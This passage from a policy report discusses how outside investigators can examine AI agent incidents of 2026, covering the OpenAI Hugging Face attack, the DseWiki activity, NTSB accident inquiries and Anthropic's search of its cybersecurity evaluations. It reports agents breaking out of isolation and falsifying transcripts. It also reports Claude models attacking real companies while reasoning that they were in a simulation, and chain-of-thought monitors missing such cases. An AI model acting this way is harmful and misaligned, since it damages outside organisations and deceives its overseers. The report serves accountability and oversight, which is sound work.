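Public traces are a poor sample of what agents did, because they come only from services that happened to keep them. DseWiki keeps every edit longer than 64 characters, so Von Arx and colleagues could rebuild most of the pages its administrator had deleted, but a few are permanently lost. The Hugging Face attackers also tried to remove evidence, and any agent that fully succeeded would be missing from the recovered data.

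A second bias is that outsiders are more likely to find agents that stand out. Around half of the usernames on DseWiki appeared to refer to OpenAI. A group of agents with ordinary names would be much harder to find on a busy site where a few hundred extra edits would go unnoticed. Investigators therefore can't tell from the discoveries so far how often agents do this, or whether OpenAI's agents do it more than other developers' agents.

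### Handling leaked material

Outside investigators can easily find passwords, private messages and personal details that an agent has exposed. HiddenLayer, a security company that studied files from the Hugging Face attack, distinguishes "public" material from material that is merely "publicly accessible". Its analysts used only sources open to others, did not log in to any of the involved companies' systems, and did not run the code they recovered.

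Those are sensible limits. In many countries it is a crime to log in with someone else's access key, even to see whether it works, but the key's owner can check. Privacy law may apply even to personal details that anyone can download.

Before publishing Swarm traces, the researchers gave Hugging Face four days' notice and OpenAI one day's. They removed credentials, personal information and details of Hugging Face's infrastructure, and withheld the names of the link shorteners and everything they could not decode. These precautions protect people, but they make it harder for others to repeat the search and look for missed links. The researchers could reduce this problem by letting a trusted second team examine the full collection.

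Investigators should save and hash what they find before they report it, since the company may quickly have it taken down. They should store the copy securely because it contains the same sensitive material as the original. They should also consider what their own visits reveal, since DseWiki publicly logs visitors' network addresses. Outsiders discovered the visits from OpenAI through this log, and it would expose an investigator's visits too.

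### Testing a developer's account

Outsiders are better at finding omissions in a developer's account than at confirming that it is complete. A single trace can disprove a claim that nothing happened, but the developer may still have left something out even when many traces are consistent with its account.

OpenAI's technical report has a section on how agents communicated inside its systems in May. The wiki posts from the same month show that the section left out some of the ways its agents were communicating, though they don't make the report false. OpenAI maintains that the wiki activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face attack, and Von Arx and colleagues also believe that different agents were responsible. The wiki agents had permission to read the web, while the attackers first had to break out of an isolated environment.

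Critics can also claim more than the traces support. *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* (Stan, 2026) emphasises that two outside researchers found the activity by searching the web. But someone at OpenAI had apparently found the wiki by 21 June, and outsiders can't tell whether a monitoring alert led them to it.

Outsiders can test a specific claim by looking for evidence in the places where it would appear if the claim were false. For example, OpenAI dated the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face to 13 July. The recovered links, which date from 9 to 13 July, are consistent with that date but are a weak test of it, because the researchers had collected links only from the period of the attack and would have missed any later ones. A better test would be to search the same services for links from the following weeks.

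## What powers and terms of access do investigators need?

Public traces can reveal an omission in a developer's account, but they rarely supply the missing records. Investigators need legal power or the developer's consent to get those records. The inquiries into two self-driving car accidents began with very different evidence.

### Uber in Tempe and Cruise in San Francisco

On 18 March 2018 a test car running Uber's driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US agency for transport accidents, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigated the crash. By law it can subpoena witnesses and documents, inspect and test vehicles, and examine a company's records.

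The board used the car's data to reconstruct what the software had done. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but changed its classification of her several times, as Smart Cities Dive reports. Each time, it disregarded her earlier movements, so it could not predict that she would walk into the car's path. With 1.2 seconds left, it identified her as a bicycle moving in front of the car, but by then it was too late to brake safely. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* quotes the board's explanation: "The system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians."

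Video from the car could have shown that it failed to brake, but not why. The NTSB also released more than 400 pages of evidence two weeks before the meeting at which it was due to assign a cause, according to Fortune (2019). Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) then gave the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety management among the contributing factors.

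After the second accident, regulators started with the company's version of events. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. California's Department of Motor Vehicles met Cruise the next day. The department later said Cruise had shown it video only up to the first stop and had not mentioned the dragging. It learned of the dragging from another agency, and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

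Cruise disputed this and hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. In its January 2024 report, the firm concluded that Cruise had tried to play the full video to regulators, but that connection problems had probably kept some of them from seeing it clearly. Staff who knew about the dragging did not point it out and relied on the video to show it. Cruise commissioned the report, which is a reason for caution, but the report severely criticized the company's leaders.

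The state had the power to demand information and withdraw permits, and the federal road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had a standing order that required companies to report such crashes. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. The company later agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. In a separate agreement with prosecutors, it admitted filing a false report and accepted a $500,000 fine.

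Those penalties came about a year after the crash. On 3 October, officials had the power to demand information, but it was of little use because they did not know that anything was missing. An AI investigator who gets only a developer's summary has the same problem. A right to copy the original transcripts would help more than a right to ask questions about the summary.

### How the safety board is designed

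The NTSB brings companies into its investigations as parties. Their engineers join specialist groups led by the board's staff, help establish the facts and may propose conclusions, but they don't write the board's analysis or vote on it. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, for example, came from a group that was led by one of its investigators and dealt only with the Tempe car's automation. The board does not let lawyers or insurers represent a party, and parties may not release information about the investigation without the board's approval. In April 2018, the board removed Tesla from an investigation into a fatal crash in California after the company published its own account of the cause.

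Under the board's rules, its investigations are meant to find facts, not to decide blame or liability, and they have no opposing sides. Police and prosecutors work separately from the board. In the Tempe case, prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

Federal law also keeps the board's report, including its finding of probable cause, out of civil lawsuits for damages. Staff can speak more freely about causes if a jury won't treat their opinion as a verdict. Injured people can still use the underlying facts, because courts can admit investigators' factual reports.

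For AI, the arrangement would address several problems that earlier inquiries met. An investigator with the board's powers could choose the transcripts, and a developer's engineers could explain an unfamiliar system without controlling the text. But the design has weaknesses that a new body would inherit:

- **It depends on the parties' expertise.** A study by the research organisation RAND, published in 2000, warned that companies facing lawsuits have a conflict of interest when they help to investigate their own accidents. The problem would be worse with AI, where few people outside the developers understand the largest models.
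- **It can only recommend.** In December 2019 the NTSB (2019) sent its recommendations from the Tempe case to the federal road-safety regulator, which was free to reject them.
- **It is slow.** The board took 20 months to assign a cause in Tempe. A developer may release and retire several models in that time, so an AI board would need to publish preliminary facts and order the preservation of models at the start.
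- **It covers transport.** The board has no authority over an agent that breaks into a company's servers.

Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, argued that the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited the scope of a crash inquiry as OpenAI limited the one into the Hugging Face attack. Fortune (2026), which reports his remark, calls for a regulator that can compel AI companies to hand over evidence. The analogy with aviation is weaker on methods. Crash investigators have decades of experience with wreckage and flight recorders, but nobody has a settled way to establish an AI agent's motive, even from subpoenaed evidence.

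### Anthropic's search of its own evaluations

Most AI incident investigations still start inside the company involved. On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic began searching records of its own cybersecurity tests. It suspended those tests the same day and had found three incidents by the next day. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), on 30 July. Anthropic reported reviewing 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet.

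In each incident, the prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Claude then attacked real organisations while trying to complete a hacking exercise:

| Model | What it did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Broke into a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of live data | Recognised that the company was real but did not stop for that reason |
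| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed, and used credentials stolen from one of them | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped after concluding that the target was real |

The two organisations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed the intrusions and might never have learned of them without the search. No outsider could have searched those records in a day.

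But the first account, from July, was incomplete and dated the earliest incidents to April. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a set of runs with internet access that the original AI-assisted search had missed. They contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. Preparing evidence for an outside reviewer therefore exposed an error before the review had produced any findings.

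Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents but no others of similar or greater severity.

That search was impressively large, but its reliability is hard to judge from four known cases. A method that missed half of all such incidents would still have a 6% chance of catching all four. Claude was also a doubtful reviewer of cases in which a model reasons that its environment is simulated. In Anthropic's tests, new monitors that read a model's chain of thought would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted such reasoning. The second-stage review did catch that incident, but Anthropic already knew about it and could check. Planting disguised test cases among the 481 million transcripts would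 give a better estimate of the miss rate.

### How the explanation changed

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. It said Claude had attacked real systems because Claude believed they were part of the exercise, a conclusion based largely on what the models had written in their chains of thought. In its later assessment, Anthropic withdrew that interpretation and said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements.

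Researchers obtained some of the new evidence by replaying the Mythos 5 run from chosen points and editing the evidence the model saw. When they made it clearer that the environment was real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions did not change much. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a separate test, researchers gave other copies of Mythos 5 the tool outputs one at a time, without the preceding context. These copies were much more likely to identify signs of a real system than the model had been during the incident.

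Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to recklessness in pursuit of a task and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify continuing. The experiments support this better than the July explanation. A model that attacked only because it sincerely mistook the real internet for a simulation should have become more careful as the signs that the internet was real grew clearer. The experiments don't establish what the model "believed", though. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity offered only weak support, and the company found no single root cause in training.

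Reruns also weakened a second reassuring finding from the July account. Only the newest of the three models had stopped, which the account described as consistent with more advanced models behaving better. But when researchers reran that model from points in its transcript, it continued the attack in most of the runs, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

Both early explanations favoured the company, though that doesn't show bad faith. Anthropic had warned in July that three incidents were not a controlled comparison, and it published the corrections and the Mythos 5 transcript itself. But anyone who had read only the July account would have blamed a faulty network setting, which could be fixed by closing the connection. Under the later account, the way the models are trained and tested also needs to change.

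METR's inquiry into the four incidents could check this account. Under the agreement Anthropic announced in September, METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with its investigators. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. Anthropic says METR will have as long as it thinks necessary. In July the company had also proposed to let METR run the models involved. As written, these terms are much broader than those OpenAI set for the Hugging Face inquiry.

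No findings from the inquiry had appeared by early November. METR published a report on Anthropic on 5 November, but it was about how much AI is speeding up the company's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* confirms that the report is separate from the work on hacking incidents.

### What current law requires

Governments increasingly require developers to report incidents. They have done much less to ensure that someone independent investigates them.

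| Law or code | Reporting | Records and investigation |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incidents within 15 days at most, or 10 for a death and 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months; the provider investigates, and authorities can demand documents and data |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents without undue delay | The European Commission can demand information, test the model and appoint independent experts |
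| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Signatories analyse the root cause themselves and send follow-up reports |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Protection for whistleblowers; no independent inquiry |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety incidents within 72 hours | A new state office for oversight; no automatic independent inquiry |

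A 2026 amendment to the EU's AI Act postponed the main high-risk duties, including logging, to 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive uses such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Investigators cannot rely on the logging duty before those dates.

When it does apply, a particularly useful provision will require a provider investigating a serious incident to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. If the same rule had covered OpenAI's software store, the company would have had to notify someone before it replaced the store and erased the agents' first message board, though it would not necessarily have had to keep a copy.

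The Commission's power over general-purpose models is the closest of these to compulsory outside investigation, because the Commission can appoint experts and require access to a model, including through its source code. But it doesn't have to use this power. It is also unclear how far the power covers models that a company uses only internally, because the Act exempts much of the research and testing done before a model reaches the market. That uncertainty would apply to HPIM, the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, which was never released.

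The code of practice is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Its reporting categories include serious cybersecurity breaches, so it fits the incidents of 2026 better than rules that apply only after someone has been hurt.

California's definitions are narrower. A model that escapes its developer's control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified some of their transcripts during a hacking test but did not physically injure anyone. A lawyer could argue either way about whether OpenAI had to report the incident.

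Reporting deadlines also tend to run from the moment a company discovers an incident or its link to the harm, so a company that never searches its transcripts has nothing to report. A competitor's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 runs, and no deadline would have started if it had not looked. According to The Decoder, METR has proposed that companies systematically log cases in which agents act against human intentions and investigate the most serious ones in depth. A legal duty to search would close this gap better than a shorter deadline.

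Late notice has already caused friction between governments and developers. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI took "way too long" to tell his government that an agent had broken into a national health database, according to Common Dreams' *AI Giants Probe 'Tens of Thousands' of Security Incidents*.

### Congress and the courts

Congress can issue subpoenas, but so far it has mostly asked for cooperation. Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a subcommittee on homeland security, sent OpenAI 16 questions about the Hugging Face attack and asked for answers by 1 October, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined an invitation to appear at a 30 September hearing (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

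METR's president, Chris Painter, told senators that policymakers needed reliable information about what AI systems had actually done (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). He urged companies and the government to publish more about capabilities, safeguards and incidents (Krishnan, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, 2026). Senator Hawley wanted developers to face the same product liability as other manufacturers. The hearing ended with no agreement on what to do next.

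Compulsory disclosure gives the public facts, but the company selects them unless the law specifies which records it must release. A liability lawsuit lets an injured party demand documents and question staff under oath, but only if someone sues and the case doesn't settle first. On 29 September, a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California over the attack. It wants a court order barring OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit". If the case proceeds, investigators could use the evidence it produces, though a court may seal the most informative parts.

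Representative Josh Gottheimer has urged Congress to pass his bipartisan Stop Rogue AI Act. In *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (2026), Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, proposes that Congress itself investigate systemic failures, with the goal of regulation. A congressional inquiry could use subpoenas without waiting for a new agency. But the politicians running it would have positions to defend, and they would need technical staff to read the transcripts.

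The companies rely on voluntary commitments. Several signed a White House accord in September, promising to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Senator Richard Blumenthal pointed out at the hearing that companies could stop regarding themselves as "morally bound" by the accord.

### Terms that matter in a voluntary agreement

Until the law changes, a developer can refuse an inquiry or set its terms. The table lists what investigators could reasonably ask for before they start.

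| Term | What to ask for | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The investigators add questions as evidence emerges, and list any that the developer excludes | A thorough answer to minor questions |
| Dates | Start before the first known sign and end after the repair, with a right to extend | Missing how the behaviour began |
| Data selection | The investigators write the searches and draw their own random sample | A misleading set of transcripts |
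| Model access | The exact versions, preserved and available for replay | Explanations that nobody can test |
| Interviews | Private conversations with staff of the investigators' choice, with protection from retaliation | Prepared answers |
| Redaction | Narrow categories, a written reason for each cut and a right to dispute it in public | Removal of embarrassing findings |
| Publication | A fixed date and no veto | Delay until the findings no longer matter |
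| Payment | None that depends on the findings, and disclosure of free services | Pressure to please the developer |

Three recent agreements between Anthropic and METR differ most on redaction and publication. Under one, Anthropic could remove any passage from METR's review of part of the company's August risk report, or veto the review's publication. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to comments, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. But the reviewers had read only the internal version of the risk report, so there was little raw evidence to remove.

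For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviewed researchers. Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, but METR could state whether Anthropic had done so and whether the report's conclusions depended on the redacted material. The report discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and a table describes which important evidence METR could and could not discuss.

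The third agreement covers the six METR staff who have had employee-like access since October. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish about risks, incidents and its practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing what it saw, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

A formal veto is a poor measure of how much readers will eventually see. The review lost nothing despite having the harshest terms, while the study lost most of its best evidence under better ones. Investigators with deeper access see more that the developer wants to hide. For an incident inquiry, the most useful clause may be the right to state which conclusions depend on removed evidence, so that readers can tell which claims they are taking on trust.

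Not every evaluator gets these terms. Anthropic plans three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first tier can carry out only narrow investigations and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is starting in that tier. Experts told Reuters that companies also compromise evaluators' independence by choosing who evaluates them. A regulator or an industry fund could reduce that problem by assigning evaluators from an approved list.

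Investigators who refuse payment from AI developers still depend on them for access. METR took no payment for the Hugging Face inquiry, but it has accepted model access and free usage from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. In August, METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, which should make it less reliant on any one developer for money, though not for access. Anthropic accepts in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no equity in a company they assess.

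### Objections to outside access

Developers have objected most strongly on the grounds of **trade secrets**. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts to METR's November report in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He conceded that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what was driving the company's progress would give competitors a roadmap and make the risks worse.

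That is a serious argument about research methods, but it applies less well to a transcript of an agent breaking into a company, where the sensitive details are usually incidental. Investigators can also read secret material without publishing it, on the developer's own computers if necessary. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, and the strictest limits information to a small group within the organisation. The NTSB faces the same problem with manufacturers' secrets, and federal law limits when it may disclose them.

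Secure review protects secrets, but readers have to trust the reviewer. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, objects to this in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Financial auditors can report a private judgement because they check standard claims against accepted rules. But she argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, so other researchers need to see the evidence and dispute what it means. Her case is strongest for findings about motive, as Anthropic's reversal illustrates. A trusted reviewer's word may be enough for a simple factual finding, such as how many systems installed a package. If evidence about motive has to stay private, a second team could examine it independently, and the developer could agree to release it after a fixed period.

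**Security** is a stronger reason to restrict copying than to refuse access. Transcripts of an attack can contain working exploits and stolen credentials, and evaluators are themselves targets. In August, METR disclosed two security incidents of its own. In one, attackers stole a key for public models, and in the other they probed its infrastructure, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Investigators can work in the developer's building on machines without an outside connection, and delay publishing details of a flaw until it is fixed. Investigators who can read logs only during short visits have less time to notice their mistakes, so the developer should give them on-site access for months rather than days.

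**Liability** gives a company's lawyers good reason to discourage frank analysis. A private agreement between the company and investigators can't solve this, because it wouldn't bind a court hearing someone else's claim. Lawmakers could copy the federal rule for the NTSB, which keeps the board's conclusions out of damages suits but leaves the facts available. The protection should not cover the original logs, or a company could keep evidence from its victims by giving it to an investigator first.

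The objection best supported by the events of 2026 is that compulsory investigations could **discourage voluntary disclosure**. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, and it found intrusions that the victims had missed. If each admission brought a long compulsory inquiry, a company might prefer not to look. Aviation deals with this by treating accidents and minor lapses differently. Airlines cannot opt out of an NTSB investigation, but pilots can report their own unintentional mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA and, within limits, avoid a penalty. An equivalent for AI could protect companies that promptly report near misses, and reserve compulsory inquiries for incidents that harm outsiders or involve serious attempts to escape control. Cruise was fined for leaving information out of its reports, and a similar penalty would give AI developers a reason to report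 fully once they have found something.
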